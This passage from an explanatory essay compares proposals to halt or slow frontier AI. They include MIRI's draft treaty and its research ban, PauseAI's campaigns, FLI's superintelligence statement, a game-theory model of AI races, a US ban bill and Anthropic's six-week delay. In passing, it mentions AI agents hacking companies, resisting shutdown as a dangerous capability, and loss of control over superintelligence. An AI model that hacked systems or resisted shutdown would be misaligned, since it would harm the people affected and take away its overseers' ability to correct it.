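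### Why the agreement bans research

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They do it anyway because better algorithms would undermine the limits on compute. Historically, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. What takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would therefore take, after five years,

10²⁴ / 3⁵ = 10²⁴ / 243 ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is below the monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in about three days. The same progress would also make the permitted runs more dangerous, because a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about 60 times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

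If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it drops below the monitoring threshold after a little over four years. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability might be falling 60-fold a year, which would shorten this to just over one year. Nobody knows whether that pace would continue once the leading developers had stopped. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which saved about two years' worth of compute on its own.

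The ban would cover work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training it across many scattered sites, and on building better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring plausible. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

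Even an imperfectly enforced ban would help a great deal. If it slowed the requirement's yearly fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the requirement would take more than 17 years to drop below the monitoring threshold.

MIRI had published no revised agreement by September 2026. Its *Summary* (2026) describes the 2025 text. In the version published in conference proceedings that July, Scher and colleagues still call the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today". The team has instead worked on gaps in the proposal. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), MIRI researchers study how to check a research ban but leave open which research it should cover.

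The words "if implemented today" have become harder to defend. The draft focuses on training because in August 2025 it was unclear whether existing models could advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues say that once models can automate a substantial part of that research, governments must also control how people use them, which would be more invasive. AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading labs, so an agreement signed in late 2026 would probably need those controls.

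### Surveillance, automated research and defence

Critics of a halt fear that it would lead to authoritarian control, and the draft agreement would have governments monitor data centres and track scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, and propose narrow mandates and transparency. They also argue that continuing development is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. This argument works only for readers who think alignment might succeed, since on the book's premises nobody would control the system. It also compares the agreement with an unregulated race, although licensing might reduce both dangers with less surveillance.

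Another objection is that AI could do the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team pursued this plan, and Anthropic still does. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. Developers would also need good reasons to trust the results. The reply is strong if AI becomes useful for alignment research at about the same time as it becomes hard to control. If it becomes useful much earlier, a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would deny researchers the systems that could help them most. However, the draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, and a council that expected AI to become useful well before it was hard to control could grant many of them.

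Others would build defences instead of halting, as societies have done with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues answer that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, with biological weapons as a possible example, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a head start. This argument is convincing for pathogens. A halt would give defenders more time, but it would not remove the need for defences, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. Many are free to download and could not be recalled under any treaty.

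### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. They would also want a globally monitored project to do the building. These conditions would have to be met first, because MIRI (2025) has written that even a single project under tight international control would most likely kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades in case five years is not enough.

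MIRI responds to the fear that the halt might never end mainly by arguing that leaders can shorten it later. But lifting the restrictions would require consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place for everyone. One of them might do this if it were behind and expected to lose the race that would follow.

Finke proposes the opposite default. The agreement would end after five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This protects against a permanent halt, but a single state that wanted to resume could refuse to agree.

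Good conditions for lifting restrictions are also hard to write. Finke describes one safety test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its restrictions too early.

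The two proposals also differ on how a single state could leave. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack its AI projects afterwards. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build and signatories might need to respond to a rival outside the agreement. Easy withdrawal weakens a halt, but Finke warns that a state is more likely to break the agreement while still a member if leaving is too hard.

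## Public campaigns, the Statement on Superintelligence and the proposed US ban

PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants a treaty similar to MIRI's draft and tries to build public pressure on governments to negotiate one. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It is now active in more than 14 countries, where volunteers demonstrate, run training events and lobby legislators. PauseAI has no connection with the "Freeze AI" walkout of October 2026, or with Stop AI, a San Francisco group that has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

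### PauseAI's treaty

Despite its name, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to make them safe and the public can control them democratically. If alignment turns out to be impossible, PauseAI would never allow such training.

Large training runs and all deployments would need approval from an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Unless the developer could guarantee safety, the agency would refuse any general-purpose model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 criterion with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

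The compute limit is ten times MIRI's, which makes the test-score limit more important. DeepSeek-R1 falls below both the parameter and compute limits, but it scored about 91% on MMLU, so only the test-score limit would have stopped it. That limit is also the hardest to enforce, because a developer learns the score after training and has a strong incentive to predict a low one.

PauseAI says that the United States, or even California alone, should stop immediately. It concedes that nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue, so it wants a treaty. In 2024 it wanted every UN member to sign. By 2025 it had decided that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and called for a new process that would include both the United States and China but that no single country could veto. These requirements seem hard to reconcile, since no process can bind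 either country without its consent. MIRI's draft instead gives each of them a veto.

### From two protesters to a thousand

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, recalled in an interview for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, had two participants. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever to focus on AI. In September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, tens of thousands of people signed up within days.

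On 21 November about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC to Downing Street to demand an international treaty. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) both give that figure, while Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds. Even the higher figure is at most a twentieth of the number who had signed up in September. Turnout has grown quickly, but from almost nothing. Alarming news seems to bring in many people who will sign up but not march.

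The February march also included Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of existing AI products. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down (Transformer, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). This was a change from 2023, when people worried about present harms mostly attacked the pause letter. The alliance is loose, however. Mills reported that Pull the Plug's next big march, with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, was about regulation and the environmental impact of data centres.

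The February marchers asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, as PauseAI says Demis Hassabis already had in principle. Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign, made a more specific demand in San Francisco that July. It wanted the head of every major laboratory to promise to pause if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he joined because of this demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The promise would require a company to stop only if its rivals also stopped, so companies could not use competition as their usual excuse for refusing. The difficulty is that someone would still have to check whether the rivals had stopped.

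### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep control. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

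The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on every training run beyond GPT-4, while the 2025 statement would prohibit only the development of superintelligence, with no time limit. The narrower target makes the statement easier to support, since someone can sign it and still want better AI for medicine, but the prohibition is harder to enforce. A developer can tell roughly whether a planned model will be bigger than GPT-4, but nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. To apply the prohibition, a government would need to limit something it can measure beforehand, such as compute, as MIRI proposes, and that would also stop many systems that are not superintelligent.

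The signatories were much more varied than those of the 2023 letter. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The number of signatures later passed 100,000, more than three times the 2023 total.

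The signatories did not all have the same policy in mind. Bengio spoke of working out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell denied that the statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, a position close to licensing. The actor Stephen Fry thought that superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding and control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was controllable, and the prohibition would be a permanent ban.

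Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticised the statement as too vague and warned that its conditions might never be met. The statement's own signatories interpret it in different ways, which supports the first complaint. FLI can fairly answer that a one-sentence statement sets a goal and leaves the details to legislators, as the 2023 statement on extinction risk did. But the 2023 statement only asked governments to treat a risk as a priority, whereas a prohibition needs a clearer boundary because it tells people what they may not do.

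On the conditions, PauseAI's position suggests the reply that nobody should build superintelligence if nobody can show it is safe. That reply is consistent and takes strong precaution to its conclusion, but it will not satisfy people who think, as Nora Belrose does, that researchers learn to make systems safe mainly by building them. The condition about public support has a different problem, which is that FLI does not say how to measure support or whose support counts. For example, a majority of Americans could approve of a system that most of the world opposed.

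FLI published its own poll of Americans with the statement. According to the announcement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73% favoured robust regulation, and only 5% favoured the existing, unregulated approach. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because the 95% presumably includes people with no opinion and people who would be happy with light regulation. The 64% is better evidence, though it is easy to agree that something should be safe first when the question mentions no drawbacks, such as later cures or a Chinese lead.

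### Would a country that stops lose to its rivals?

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the statement by arguing that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and to invest more than $53 billion. On this view, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither raced.

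Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to dispute this. Two of the seven authors work at FLI, which had called for the prohibition. In their model two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. Four variables determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser is no worse off than the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
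- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. The higher it is, the less a head start guarantees victory.

If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which costs both states C. A pausing state that wins has no such risk. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. Suppose that the other state pauses. Then a state does best to pause too if

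C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. There is a second, higher threshold above which it should pause even if the other races:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

Comparing these thresholds for the two states gives four possible outcomes. The figures below are for the case where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). With the head start in the last column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

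| Outcome | Equal rivals (Δ = 0) | Clear leader (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the other races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Between equal rivals, a mutual pause is stable once each government thinks that losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A government that took extinction seriously would probably put C much higher than that. But a mutual race is also stable up to 8.9, and in that range a government that expects its rival to race will race too. Inspections therefore matter, as do conditional promises like the one Stop the AI Race wants from companies. A smaller prize also helps, since with W at 0.7 the two thresholds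 for equal rivals fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

The model's main weakness is its definition of a pause. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, and that superintelligence is certain to be safe, so q and D are both zero in the first section's calculation. Even a state that pauses alone against an equal rival has an 18% chance of winning. A pause in this sense is closer to careful development than to the halt FLI wants.

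The assumption matters most for a country that stops alone. In the model only the winner's choice affects the risk, so pausing alone makes the world safer only because the pausing state might still win. A country that had really stopped would have no chance of winning, so racing would be better however large C is. The case for a mutual halt is stronger. If both states really stop, and each values that result no more highly than defeat, a state that broke the agreement would have an 85% chance of gaining a prize worth 1 and a 15% chance of losing C. Breaking the agreement would then be worse than keeping it once C exceeds about 5.7. The model therefore gives some support to a treaty and almost none to PauseAI's request that the United States or California go first.

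The 15% is also a rough estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on the survey of AI researchers that MIRI's team also cites. That survey shows how many respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is compatible with many averages. It also does not separate the risk of racing from the risk of careful development. If the risk is 5%, the thresholds for equal rivals become 2.9 and 5.2. The second falls because the model ties speed to risk, so a state that takes fewer risks also gains less by racing.

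The paper acknowledges other simplifications. Real governments can change course, and they face elections. More than two countries may compete, which would probably make a mutual pause harder. A loser might build its own superintelligence anyway. The model also gives both states the same C, though one government may fear losing control far more than the other. Neither state in the model can keep developing while spending more on safety, which the paper says is probably the best option in some narrow range of cases.

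They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the national safety institutes created that year. They do not mention that Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also say that a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates FLI's 64%. That poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, but many people who believe that might still oppose a prohibition.

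### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal ban on superintelligence. According to their summary (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), nobody could develop or deploy it. The summary gives no condition for lifting this rule, so it is a ban in the strict sense. The bill would also halt "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The halt could be fairly short, because it could end before scientists had solved alignment.

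Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". The agency would monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

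The bill's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. FLI's definition is narrower, requiring a system to outperform all humans at most tasks. The summary of the bill does not specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert. On a plain reading, some models already on sale would qualify, and the agency would have to supervise their destruction. The bill's sponsors may not intend this, but a company facing dissolution would want a clearer definition before training a model. The bill's definition also has a second part, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This part is closer to MIRI's definition and better fits the sponsors' stated fear.

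Sanders and Casar answer the objection about rivals by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. But the US ban would take effect whether or not those agreements were in place. If they failed, the United States would be stopping alone, the case in which the model by Roussel and colleagues is least encouraging.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Its sponsors are in the minority, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

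### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that developers slow frontier development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse filters, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

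This is one company's voluntary pause, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. If Nick Bostrom is right that current leads last a few months, a leading developer can give up six weeks without falling behind. The 14-day wait resembles the pause before deployment that Bostrom recommends but is much shorter.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its reaction to Amodei's essay that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of that time. A smaller effect is to be expected, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue.

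The estimate gives advocates of a halt a good argument that one company slowing down cannot replace an agreement. If the danger arrives two days later, alignment researchers gain almost nothing unless the six weeks of extra work on the next model are unusually productive. Sceptics of a halt can reply that the delay was meant to make one model safer, which it may do even if the frontier hardly slows. They can add that a company has now delayed a major training run without an incident forcing it to, which critics of the 2023 letter had said companies would not do. Neither reply shows that Anthropic would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead. Stop the AI Race asks for a promise that would cover that case, because the company would have to stop for as long as its rivals did.
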